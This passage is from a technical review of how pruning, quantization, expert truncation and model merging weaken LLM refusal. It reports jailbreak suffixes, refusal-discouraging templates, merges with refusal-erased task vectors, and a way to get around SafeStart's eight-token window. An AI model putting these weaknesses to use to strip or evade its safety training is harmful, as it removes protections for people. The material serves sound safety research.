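Von Rad and colleagues compared Minitron and Low-Rank Clone with two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and three quantization methods, AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant. SparseGPT resembles Wanda but also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those removed. The researchers applied the methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested the reliability of the 17 resulting compressed models on 30 datasets.

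Their safety score has three parts: refusing plainly worded misuse requests, resisting jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal. The combined score averages the share of each part that the compressed model kept:

| Model and method | Refuses misuse | Resists jailbreaks | Avoids over-refusal | Safety score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 86.97 | 86.97 | 57.00 | 100% |
| Wanda, 50% | 77.85 | 90.97 | 61.50 | 100.67% |
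| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.54 | 90.97 | 65.00 | 95.70% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 88.67 | 37.00 | 62.00 | 84.42% |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 35.95 | 87.90 | 66.50 | 86.36% |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 35.60 | 87.90 | 63.00 | 84.18% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 90.97 | 86.97 | 54.00 | 100% |
| Wanda, 50% | 85.86 | 35.00 | 51.50 | 76.67% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.90 | 59.54 | 51.50 | 86.82% |
| Low-Rank Clone | 81.18 | 35.00 | 46.50 | 71.86% |

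Pruning with Wanda at 50% lowered Llama's refusal of misuse requests by nine points and Qwen's by five. Qwen's combined safety score fell, but Llama's did not, because gains on the other two parts offset the loss. The gain on over-refusal may be a symptom of the same problem, since a model that refuses less of everything also refuses fewer harmless requests.

Qwen's low combined score comes almost entirely from jailbreaks, and there are reasons to doubt those figures. The researchers' automated judge agreed with human labels on all 13 sampled misuse replies but on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies. In the published table, 13 of the 19 jailbreak scores also match a misuse score to two decimal places, often one for a different model or method. The two tests use different prompts, so this many matches are very unlikely to be chance, and some of the figures may be copying errors.

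The doubtful scores affect the study's main safety finding, a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and retained safety. The correlation is 0.83 when calculated with the misuse scores alone, so models that kept more of their general performance also tended to keep more of their refusal of plain harmful requests. This makes the study weaker evidence that performance and safety are unrelated. Kadadekar found quantized models whose text quality stayed stable while refusal collapsed, which is better evidence that a developer can't infer one from the other.

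A developer who ran only knowledge tests would still miss large losses in refusal and instruction following. The two Minitron models kept 92% and 95% of Llama's knowledge score but refused only about 36% of misuse requests, compared with Llama's 87%. They also satisfied fewer than half as many prompts on a test of instruction following. They seem to have lost much of what the original learned in chat training. A likely reason for the drop in refusals is that the distillation text contained few harmful requests, which would have given the smaller models little chance to copy Llama's refusals.

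Deleting even a few layers can greatly weaken refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* removed two to seven layers from each of four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. It chose the layers that least changed the direction of the residual stream, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the stream entering and leaving the layer. Before any retraining, the models' refusal rates on unsafe requests fell from 66–97% to 29–51%.

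In the Llama and Qwen models, all the deleted layers came from around the middle of the network or later. Deleting layers can therefore disrupt refusal even if it spares the block about a third of the way through, which was the most influential in transplant experiments. But all four models also lost almost all their ability to call software functions or solve mathematics problems, so a developer would have noticed that something was wrong.

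### When the refusal direction moves

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned half of the weights in some copies of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and quantized other copies. They then repeated Arditi and colleagues' tests, which erase and add a refusal direction, and found that a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model.

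Pruning often changed where this direction arose. In four of the five pruned models, the most effective direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original, while in the four quantized models it came from the same place. Its similarity to the original direction was between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning and at least 0.99 after quantization. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this difference explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

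They measured harmful compliance by phrase matching on 100 requests. The condition that the paper calls "vanilla" leaves out the markers that normally surround a user's message, so it doesn't represent ordinary use. The two conditions with varied sampling draw five replies to each request while changing the settings for randomness. The last condition adds a string of characters that attackers have optimised to cause compliance:

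| Model | Normal chat markers, varied sampling | No markers ("vanilla") | No markers, varied sampling | Jailbreak suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 0.6% | 16% | 27% | 9% |
| Wanda, general calibration | 2.2% | 17% | 31.6% | 24% |
| Wanda, safety calibration | 0% | 17% | 26% | 13% |
| Magnitude pruning | 1% | 60% | 49.6% | 35% |
| Llama 3, original | 5.4% | 1% | 4.6% | 1% |
| Wanda, general calibration | 11.2% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
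| Wanda, safety calibration | 7% | 1% | 7.6% | 4% |

Llama 2 still refused almost everything after losing half its weights when prompts included its normal chat markers. Pruning weakened refusal mainly when the markers were missing or the jailbreak suffix was added. Magnitude pruning raised compliance from 16% to 60% without the markers, and Wanda with general calibration data raised it from 9% to 24% with the suffix. Testing only normally formatted requests would have missed most of this damage.

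The safety calibration data consisted of harmful requests paired with Llama 2's refusals. The general calibration data consisted of ordinary instructions, with anything related to safety filtered out. Safety calibration gave equal or lower compliance in every condition, which is expected if Wanda otherwise discards weights that serve only refusal. Average accuracy on five general tests was only 1.7 points lower than with general calibration in Llama 2 and 0.3 points lower in Llama 3. However, the test requests came from the same collection as the calibration requests, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harm.

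The same results count against the paper's explanation. Safety calibration moved the refusal direction further than general calibration did. In Llama 2, similarity to the original direction was 0.35 with safety calibration and 0.54 with general calibration; in Llama 3, it was 0.73 and 0.90. If a moved direction caused the loss of refusal, safety calibration should have made the models less safe. Some of the movement may also be an artefact of comparing directions from different layers and token positions. The only pruned model whose direction came from the same layer and token position as the original also had the highest similarity.

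A model can also stop refusing even when its refusal direction hasn't moved. The compliance results above include no quantized models, but Kadadekar measured the direction in quantized copies of several models. Its similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every copy, including those whose refusal had collapsed. The direction can stay the same while the signal along it weakens or later layers respond to it less, so a developer can't confirm that a compressed model still refuses just by checking its refusal direction.

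### Can light pruning make a model safer?

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used Wanda to remove up to 20% of the weights from the chat models Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, then tested them on 225 harmful tasks placed inside jailbreak prompts. Moderate pruning made the models resist more jailbreaks without lowering their scores on standard benchmarks, and the benefit was larger in models that were safer to begin with. *Compressed but Compromised?* (2025) likewise found that removing 10% to 30% of the weights helped, but removing more did harm.

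Pruning doesn't always make a model refuse more. When Elluru and colleagues removed 30% of the weights of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, it refused less often and gave slightly more harmful answers. But it had answered most of the harmful requests even before pruning, so it may have had little tendency to refuse that pruning could strengthen.

Hasan and colleagues observed that attention became sharper in the pruned models, concentrating on fewer tokens. They suggest that this helped the models focus on the harmful task rather than the distracting text around it. But sharper attention might be a side effect of pruning that didn't cause the extra refusals. A researcher could test this by sharpening the attention of an unpruned model, which only requires multiplying its attention scores by a constant, and checking whether the model resists more jailbreaks.

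Pruned models may resist some jailbreaks because they have become worse at following them. Many jailbreaks depend on the model playing a role or obeying odd rules about format. A model that has lost some of this skill may ignore the trick and respond to the harmful request as if it stood alone. The results for the half-pruned Llama that von Rad and colleagues tested fit this explanation. Its instruction-following score fell from 28.3 to 20.7, it refused fewer plain misuse requests and it resisted slightly more jailbreaks, although the jailbreak figure is one of the doubtful ones. A researcher could test the explanation by putting harmless tasks inside the same jailbreak prompts. If the pruned model also fails to follow the role or format there, lost skill probably accounts for at least part of its resistance.

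Errors by automated judges can also make pruned models look safer. Xu and colleagues pruned Llama 2 models and Tülu 2, a family of instruction-tuned models built on them, and scored the toxicity of their text. Heavy magnitude pruning brought the scores close to zero, but only because the output was no longer proper language. Such errors are a serious problem at 50% sparsity, but they probably don't explain the benefits of light pruning. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the pruned models' behaviour began to diverge strongly from the original at around 40% sparsity, and few of LLaVA's replies were incoherent at 30%.

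Pruned models may resist some jailbreaks because they have lost the skill to follow them, which seems at least as plausible an explanation as sharper attention. Lost skill would be a poor basis for a defence, because it would help only against jailbreaks that are hard to follow, and an attacker could switch to a simpler one.

### Quantization as a comparison

Quantization changes almost every weight, but only slightly. With 4 bits, a weight can take 16 values. If neighbouring values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3, whereas pruning would make it zero. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, quantization changed refusal of plain misuse requests by about 3 points at most. Unstructured pruning of half the weights lowered it by 5 to 9 points, and the 2:4 pattern lowered it by 7 to 27.

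Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, provide the broadest evidence that quantization is usually harmless. They tested nine chat models at three levels of precision and six sampling temperatures, and had six other models judge about 322,000 replies. Storing the weights in 4 bits left harmful compliance unchanged or reduced it in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which initially had the weakest safety and whose harmful compliance rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures did not systematically worsen the effect of quantization, but they made vulnerable models much less consistent in whether they refused.

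Kadadekar's results are much less reassuring. Nine of the 45 copies kept their text quality but lost much of their refusal. Seven of those nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods used for only 11 of the 45 copies. Q4_K_M is also a 4-bit format, but it changed refusal by at most 2.7 points in the six models, according to the main judge, so the number of bits doesn't determine the effect. AWQ and GPTQ both use calibration data to determine which errors matter most, so they may weaken refusal for the same reason as Wanda, but Kadadekar did not test this.

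The two studies also measured different things. Prasad and Pal counted harmful answers, while Kadadekar counted refusals. A damaged model that stops refusing but gives useless answers looks worse on Kadadekar's measure than on theirs. The largest losses Kadadekar found were in small models, with drops of 62 and 68 points in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 55 points in Phi-2.

How strongly a model favoured refusal before compression probably explains part of the variation. Suppose compression lowers the logit of a refusing first token by 2 relative to a complying one. A refusing token with a probability of 99.9% would fall to 99.3%, and the model would still hardly ever comply. One with a probability of 80% would fall to 35%, and the model would comply with most requests. This explanation would fit both the rise in SmolLM3-3B and the finding by Hasan and colleagues that safer models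 benefited more from light pruning.

Average refusal rates can also hide changes in which requests a model refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests in which the weights stayed the same but the software stored attention's record of earlier tokens, the KV cache, with fewer bits. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of 320 harmful requests at normal precision and 76.6% with a 3-bit cache, but it also complied with 12% of the requests it had previously refused, or about 25. If those included the most dangerous requests, the model became less safe even though it refused more often.

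The damage can also appear suddenly. In the same tests, Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of requests at normal precision, 71.6% at 3 bits and 13.4% at 2 bits. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate had already fallen from 51.9% to 32.8% at 3 bits. A model's refusal rate at one precision is therefore a poor guide to its rate at the next lower precision, or to another model's rate at the same precision.

### Protecting refusal during and after pruning

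Adding harmful requests and refusals to the calibration data is probably the easiest protection, because it requires no retraining. The choice of calibration data also has a large effect on other skills. When Von Rad and colleagues replaced SparseGPT's usual web text with reasoning problems, the pruned Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.9% to 55%. They did not test whether this weakened refusal. It could, because only a fixed number of weights can be kept, and those kept for mathematics may displace some that refusal depends on.

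Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair models after pruning. They took the original model's refusal direction $r$ and, in one layer, changed each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\, r r^{\mathsf T} W$$

The added term strengthens the layer's existing output along the refusal direction, and the small number $\alpha$ controls by how much. In Llama 2 pruned with general calibration data, compliance under the jailbreak suffix fell from 24% to about 14%, a relative drop of 41%. Accuracy on the five general tests changed by at most two points. But those tests contain no harmless requests that sound risky, so they don't measure whether the repair increased over-refusal. The edit also makes many of the layer's zero weights nonzero, which slightly reduces the compression.

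*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), which decides which components to skip while the model is running. It uses a quick partial computation to estimate which components matter for the current input, and keeps those that matter for safety. The paper reports that AAPP produces higher refusal rates than ordinary dynamic pruning with the same amount of computation. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) works on vision-language models that have already been pruned. It finds the attention heads that contribute most to safety and restores some of their pruned neurons. Both methods rely on correctly identifying the parts that support refusal, and studies of unpruned models disagree about where those parts are.

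Developers who retrain a pruned model can put safety examples in the training data, but they have to check how often it refuses harmless requests as well as unsafe ones. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, the pruned SmolLM2 model refused 75% of unsafe requests and 21% of harmless ones after training on an even mixture that included safety examples. After training on a mixture that a planning algorithm had chosen to restore average benchmark scores, it refused 43% of unsafe requests and 8% of harmless ones. The safety examples also passed on the original model's faults, because the unpruned model had written the answers in them. The original Qwen model refused 51% of harmless requests, and its pruned copy refused 59% after training on the even mixture. More than four times as much training reduced this only to 52%.

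*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) proposes pruning the parts of a model that produce unsafe behaviour. The similar edit by Orgad and colleagues also increased over-refusal, so a higher refusal rate after such pruning is an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests on the same subjects.

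## Do mixture-of-experts models still refuse when fewer experts run?

A mixture-of-experts model already skips most of its experts on each token, and its operator can save time by skipping a few more. Unlike pruning, this does not remove the same weights for every input. Some models answer many more harmful requests when fewer experts run, although their scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly change. Developers can also delete experts permanently to save memory or remove dangerous knowledge.

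### How the router weights its experts

For each token, the router scores all the experts in a layer, and the layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Its output is

$$y(x) = g_s(x)\,f_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T_k(x)} w_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $T_k(x)$ the set of chosen experts, $f_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$ and $w_i(x)$ its weight. Some models also have a shared expert $f_s$, which processes every token and has its own weight $g_s(x)$.

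Most routers convert their scores into shares that sum to one across all the experts. Some models then renormalise by dividing each chosen expert's share by the chosen experts' total, so that the weights sum to one again. Others use the shares as they are. If the four chosen experts have shares of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the operator drops the last one, their total weight falls from 0.60 to 0.55 without renormalisation. With renormalisation, the total stays at one and each remaining expert counts for slightly more.

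An operator drops experts by lowering $k$, which Potraghloo and colleagues call truncation. They cite Chen, Lai and colleagues, who tested twelve models and recommended starting with about two thirds of the usual experts because this preserved 98.8% of accuracy on average.

The hardware has to read an expert's weights if any request in the batch uses that expert, so truncation saves time by reducing the number of experts used. Potraghloo and colleagues timed six models and found that truncation made them generate text 15% to 28% faster in batches of eight requests. In batches of 128, four of the six gained at most 5%, because a large batch uses nearly every expert anyway.

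### Refusal under truncation

The researchers tested nine models on the same 472 harmful requests, with all the usual experts and with about two thirds of them. The table gives harmful compliance rates for plain requests and for requests inside a template that forbids apologies and disclaimers:

| Model | Experts per token | Renormalises | Plain requests | Refusal discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
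| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | No | 7.6% → 7.6% | 46.6% → 65.0% |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | No | 3.4% → 2.8% | 24.2% → 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | No | 12.3% → 15.7% | 43.6% → 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 6 → 4 | No | 18.9% → 18.9% | 37.5% → 36.9% |
| Qwen2-57B | 8 → 6 | No | 3.6% → 4.0% | 45.3% → 47.7% |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | Yes | 37.3% → 32.4% | 86.9% → 81.6% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | Yes | 8.7% → 9.5% | 41.7% → 42.6% |
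| Qwen3-30B | 8 → 6 | Yes | 1.3% → 1.3% | 10.0% → 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | Yes | 1.7% → 1.1% | 6.6% → 5.9% |

When the wording discouraged refusal, harmful compliance rose by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. All three increases are well above the 2.75 points by which reruns of unmodified models varied. Moonlight and Qwen3 became safer, and the other four models showed no clear change.

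Tests with plain requests alone would have shown little of this. Qwen1.5-MoE's rate of harmful replies to them stayed exactly the same because 14 replies became harmful and 14 became safe. That is 28 changed labels, compared with 9 when the original model was rerun.

When humans rather than the automated judge labelled the answers, the rise in harmful answers shrank to 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The 2.5-point rise could be chance, and it becomes 4.7 points if partial answers count as harmful. Truncation produced more partial answers, and the automated judge labelled most of them harmful. The evidence for a rise is therefore much weaker in DeepSeek-V2-Lite than in Qwen1.5-MoE.

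Running fewer experts lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.7 in OLMoE and 1.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so MMLU would have given little sign that the models complied with more harmful requests. A test of over-refusal would also have been misleading, because Qwen1.5-MoE refused 18.8% of harmless requests, down from 24.0%, which looks like an improvement. General damage doesn't seem to explain the rise in harmful compliance. A 4-bit copy of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version running fewer experts, but its harmful compliance rate was 8.5 points lower than the original's.

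Dropping more experts made the problem worse. With half its usual experts, OLMoE's harmful compliance rate rose from 24.2% to 60.2%.

### Why the start of the reply matters

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and the computation at the prompt's last token produces the reply's first token. In Qwen1.5-MoE, truncation turned 101 safe replies into harmful ones, and 92 of these differed from the original reply at the first token. This fits the finding that safety training mainly affects a reply's opening.

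To test whether the start of a response causes the rest, the researchers ran fewer experts for only the prompt and the first token, then let the original model finish. This reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful compliance in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. When they did the reverse, running all the usual experts for the prompt and first token and fewer afterwards, harmful compliance rose by at most 0.9 points in any of the three affected models.

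Truncation weakened the refusal signal at the last token of the prompt. Restoring the signal's original strength along the refusal direction removed 97% of the increase due to the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. Restoring random directions had no such effect.

The shift was about the same size in refusals that survived as in those that didn't. Refusals were more likely to survive when the original model had been more confident in their first token. In Qwen1.5-MoE, truncation turned 70% of the least confident third of refusals into harmful answers, but only 13% of the most confident third. This is direct evidence that a similar disturbance overturns weak refusals more often than firm ones, which could also explain the results for pruning and quantization.

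Other ways of dropping experts point to the same part of the computation. Top-p routing keeps adding experts until their combined weight reaches a threshold. Threshold skipping drops any expert whose weight is small compared with the largest. The researchers adjusted both to run about as many experts as truncation while writing the reply, but the methods differ in how many they run at the last token of the prompt:

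| Method in Qwen1.5-MoE | Average experts at the prompt's last token | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold skipping | 3.37 | −1.9 points |
| Truncation | 3 | +18.4 points |
| Top-p routing | 2.39 | +30.1 points |

In both OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, harmful compliance rose more under methods that ran fewer experts at that token. But the methods differ in other ways, and top-p routing lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's score on school mathematics by 7.9 points, so the number of experts at one token may not fully explain the rise.

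### SafeStart

The remedy, SafeStart, runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that. Most of a long reply comes after the eighth token, so this loses little speed. With eight or 32 requests at a time, SafeStart kept at least 85% of truncation's speedup.

When the wording discouraged refusal, harmful compliance changed by −0.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, +0.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and +1.3 in OLMoE, compared with the original models. The researchers then fixed every setting and tested 889 new requests:

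| Model | Rise with truncation | Rise with SafeStart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points |
| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |

SafeStart also helped with LExI, a published method that gives each layer its own number of experts. On a separate set of 448 requests, LExI raised OLMoE's harmful compliance rate from 15.6% to 46.4%, and adding SafeStart lowered it to 18.5%.

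SafeStart is weaker when a jailbreak moves the decision to refuse past the eighth token. With the template that dictates the answer's opening words, truncation raised Ling-lite's harmful compliance by 6.8 points, and SafeStart raised it by 12.5. Running all the experts for the first 32 tokens instead of eight reduced the rise to 1.5 points, but it slows the model more. The researchers did no adaptive testing, and someone who knew about the eight-token limit could look for prompts that delay the harmful part of the reply.

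### Is lost weight the cause?

In a model that doesn't renormalise, truncation does two things at once. It removes experts, and it lowers the total weight of those that remain. Potraghloo and colleagues separated the two effects. They also tried replacing the lowest-ranked chosen expert with the next one in line, at the same weight. The figures are changes in harmful compliance, in points, when the wording discouraged refusal:

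| Change | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| All experts kept, total weight lowered | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
| Experts removed, total weight restored | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| One expert replaced, same weight | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.3 |

Lowering the weight alone increased harmful compliance in all three models, and it can account for the whole effect of truncation in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the missing expert had a larger effect than the lower weight. In OLMoE, truncation increased harmful compliance by about twice the sum of the two changes' separate effects, so the changes seem to reinforce each other.

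When Ling-lite runs fewer experts, it normally renormalises, meaning it rescales the weights of those that remain. With this rescaling, running fewer experts raised its harmful compliance by only 0.8 points. When the researchers left the weights unchanged, the rise was 5.7 points. Across the nine models tested, all five that don't renormalise became clearly less safe at some level of truncation. Of the four that renormalise, only Qwen3 became clearly less safe, and only when it ran two experts instead of eight, which also cut its score on school mathematics from 92.7% to 3.1%.

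Renormalising therefore seems to protect refusal, but an operator can't rely on it. Harmful compliance still rose by 12.3 points in Qwen1.5-MoE with the total weight restored. Renormalising didn't help DeepSeek-V2-Lite with plain requests, where harmful compliance rose by 4.2 points with the weight restored and by 3.4 under ordinary truncation.

### Deleting or merging experts for good

Truncation leaves every expert in memory, so a developer who wants a smaller model has to delete experts or merge several into one. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by the typical size of its weighted output on calibration data and delete the lowest-scoring ones. They report almost no loss in code generation after deleting half the experts from large models.

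Results this good depend on the model and the calibration data. Potraghloo and colleagues tried the same method on two smaller models, calibrating on general conversations. After they removed a quarter of the experts, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 30.0 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 51.9 in OLMoE. They judged the models too damaged for a useful safety comparison.

Permanently deleting experts might affect refusal for two reasons. Tokens that would have used a deleted expert go to the next-ranked one, much as in the replacement test above, which raised harmful compliance by 5 to 12 points. Refusal can also depend on a few experts, and a method that scores experts on ordinary text may delete some of them. But if the deleted experts rarely run, most prompts would be unaffected.

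Another drawback of merging is that the router can no longer choose between the merged experts. If one expert outputs 4 for a token and another outputs −2, their average is 1, which may be wrong whichever expert suited the token.

The most direct evidence comes from Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*. They compressed Qwen3-30B and ERNIE-4.5-21B with different proportions of safety data. The effects of deleting or merging experts depended heavily on that proportion, and the merging method HC-SMoE gave the least stable results. Quantization was generally more stable, but it also changed behaviour.

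Benchmark scores could hide the changes. Some heavily pruned models looked more stable on certain fairness benchmarks, but their replies to identical prompts had drifted further from the original model's. *RAZOR* (2026), which describes another method for deleting experts, warns that safety-related replies can change even if average performance doesn't. Its eight pruned models are public, so other researchers could compare their refusals with the originals'.

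### Experts built to be removed

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, use deletion to remove dangerous knowledge. Their method, REX, moves the knowledge into new experts, which the developer deletes before releasing the model. The developer can keep a full version for authorised users. REX works in four steps:

1. In each layer, copy the eight experts that the router uses much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and weaken the originals.
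2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while ordinary text updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a short round of unlearning, which disrupts the remaining experts' internal response to hazardous text.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU but only 15% of its questions. Much of the lost MMLU accuracy was therefore in legitimate knowledge close to the hazardous subject.

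Putting the deleted experts back into the final Qwen model raised its WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so those experts held enough knowledge to restore most of the original score. But deletion alone may not remove enough knowledge. In another model, Intern-S2, deletion lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the unlearning step then reduced it to 29.6%. Deleting the same number of old experts at random left the score at 78.9%.

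The removal also withstood further training better than RMU, a standard unlearning method. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, the Qwen model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

However, the comparison favours REX because Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back during fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge that the training brought back. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so any hazardous knowledge that returns during their fine-tuning would stay in the model.

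These tests measure knowledge and general ability, not refusal. A model that lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon is safer on that subject even if a jailbreak gets past its refusals. For other harmful requests, the public model still relies on its refusals, which the retraining and deletion could have weakened.

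## Does merging models keep their safety training?

Developers merge models to combine their skills without further training, for example to give a chat model the abilities of a model specialised in mathematics. Merging doesn't preserve each model's behaviour exactly, so the merged model may refuse harmful requests less often than the chat model did. How much refusal is lost depends mostly on how firmly the chat model refused and on what the other models learned. Testing with a fixed set of harmful requests measures this loss poorly, because two merged models with similar scores can respond very differently to jailbreaks.

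### Adding and averaging weights

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the model that the others started from, and $\theta_i$ the weights after fine-tuning on skill $i$. The task vector is the difference, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$. A merge adds scaled task vectors to the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

The number $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly skill $i$ counts. Developers call this plain version task arithmetic. Other common methods differ in how they combine the weights or prepare the task vectors:

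- Linear averaging takes a weighted mean of the models. With two models and equal weights, this is the same as adding half of each task vector.
- SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line. Models fine-tuned from the same start differ so little that the arc and the line almost coincide.
- TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then finds whether the positive or negative changes have the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign.
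- DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. DARE-TIES then applies the sign rule.

Suppose a harm classifier changed two weights by +0.2 and −0.2, while a model trained to refuse changed them by +0.8 and +0.8. Linear averaging changes the weights by +0.5 and +0.3, so the second weight moves in the wrong direction for the classifier. TIES moves the second weight further in that direction, by the full +0.8, because the positive changes have the larger total and it discards the classifier's −0.2. DARE can occasionally preserve the smaller change, if the random draw keeps the −0.2 and drops the opposing +0.8.

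There is a mathematical limit on the damage from averaging. Song and Zheng give a bound for two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) + \tfrac{C}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $C$ measures how sharply the loss can curve. The last term is small when the models are close together, which helps explain why models with the same starting point merge well. If the loss measures refusal of harmful requests, and one model refuses reliably while the other doesn't, the bound still allows the merged model's loss to be halfway between theirs. $C$ is also hard to estimate for a large language model, so a developer can't use the bound to predict how many refusals will survive.

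### One unsafe ingredient

In an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged specialist models with safety-trained ones by the usual methods. They found that the merged models could inherit a specialist's poor safety along with its skill. To address this, they generated synthetic safety examples and chose the merge weights so that the merged model would do well on both those examples and the specialist subjects.

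*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this remedy needs new data and another round of optimisation for every merge. Hammoud and colleagues measured safety by having Llama Guard label replies to fixed prompts, so their results don't show how the merged models would respond to someone who kept trying to get past their refusals.

### What 120 merges did to refusal

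To separate the possible causes, Ma, Shi and colleagues merged two task vectors, one at a time, into three chat models. One task vector came from fine-tuning on mathematics. The other came from a public copy of the chat model whose refusal direction someone had erased from the weights, much as Arditi and colleagues did. The researchers used four merging methods at five strengths, which made 120 merged models. They sent each one 400 harmful requests and counted a reply as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. The table gives harmful compliance rates for task arithmetic:

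| Chat model | Task vector | Before merging | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 19.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| | Refusal removed | 19.5% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| | Refusal removed | 17.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 48.3% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| | Refusal removed | 48.3% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

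Averaged over the four methods, the refusal-stripped task vector at full strength raised harmful compliance to 61% in Qwen and 54% in Llama. The slight apparent safety gain in both models from the mathematics task vector was largely a scoring artefact. Many of the requests asked for copyrighted text, and the judges labelled some of the replies harmful even though the benchmark's own check for word-for-word copying did not flag them.

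Mistral answered almost half of the requests before merging, and both task vectors made it refuse even fewer. The vector for a harmless skill did about as much damage as the one meant to remove refusals. This fits the results for pruning and for running fewer experts, where weak refusals were easier to overturn than firm ones. But Mistral was the only weakly trained model in the grid, so the evidence for this pattern in merging comes from one model.

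The last column shows the fine-tuned models themselves, because with one task vector and $\lambda = 1$ the formula gives $\theta_0 + (\theta_1 - \theta_0) = \theta_1$. The 65.2% for Mistral with mathematics therefore measures damage from fine-tuning, not from merging. Adding only a fifth of the task vector did much less damage, but adding three fifths did nearly as much as adding all of it.

At the same merging strength, the four methods gave harmful compliance rates within 3.5 points of each other. Ma, Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the task vector, not the merging algorithm. But their experiment was a weak test of this because each merge used only one task vector. TIES therefore had no conflicting signs to resolve, and a weighted average of a chat model and one fine-tuned copy is the same as task arithmetic. Methods can differ much more when a merge combines several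 task vectors.

### Merged models under attack

The researchers also tested some of the models on 50 of the requests with an automated search, which adjusts the wording of each request to defeat the particular model. These are the harmful compliance rates on the same 50 requests, with $\lambda = 0.6$ for the merged models:

| Model | Fixed prompts | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmerged | 24% | 48% |
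| with mathematics | 10% | 28% |
| with refusal removed | 52% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmerged | 20% | 22% |
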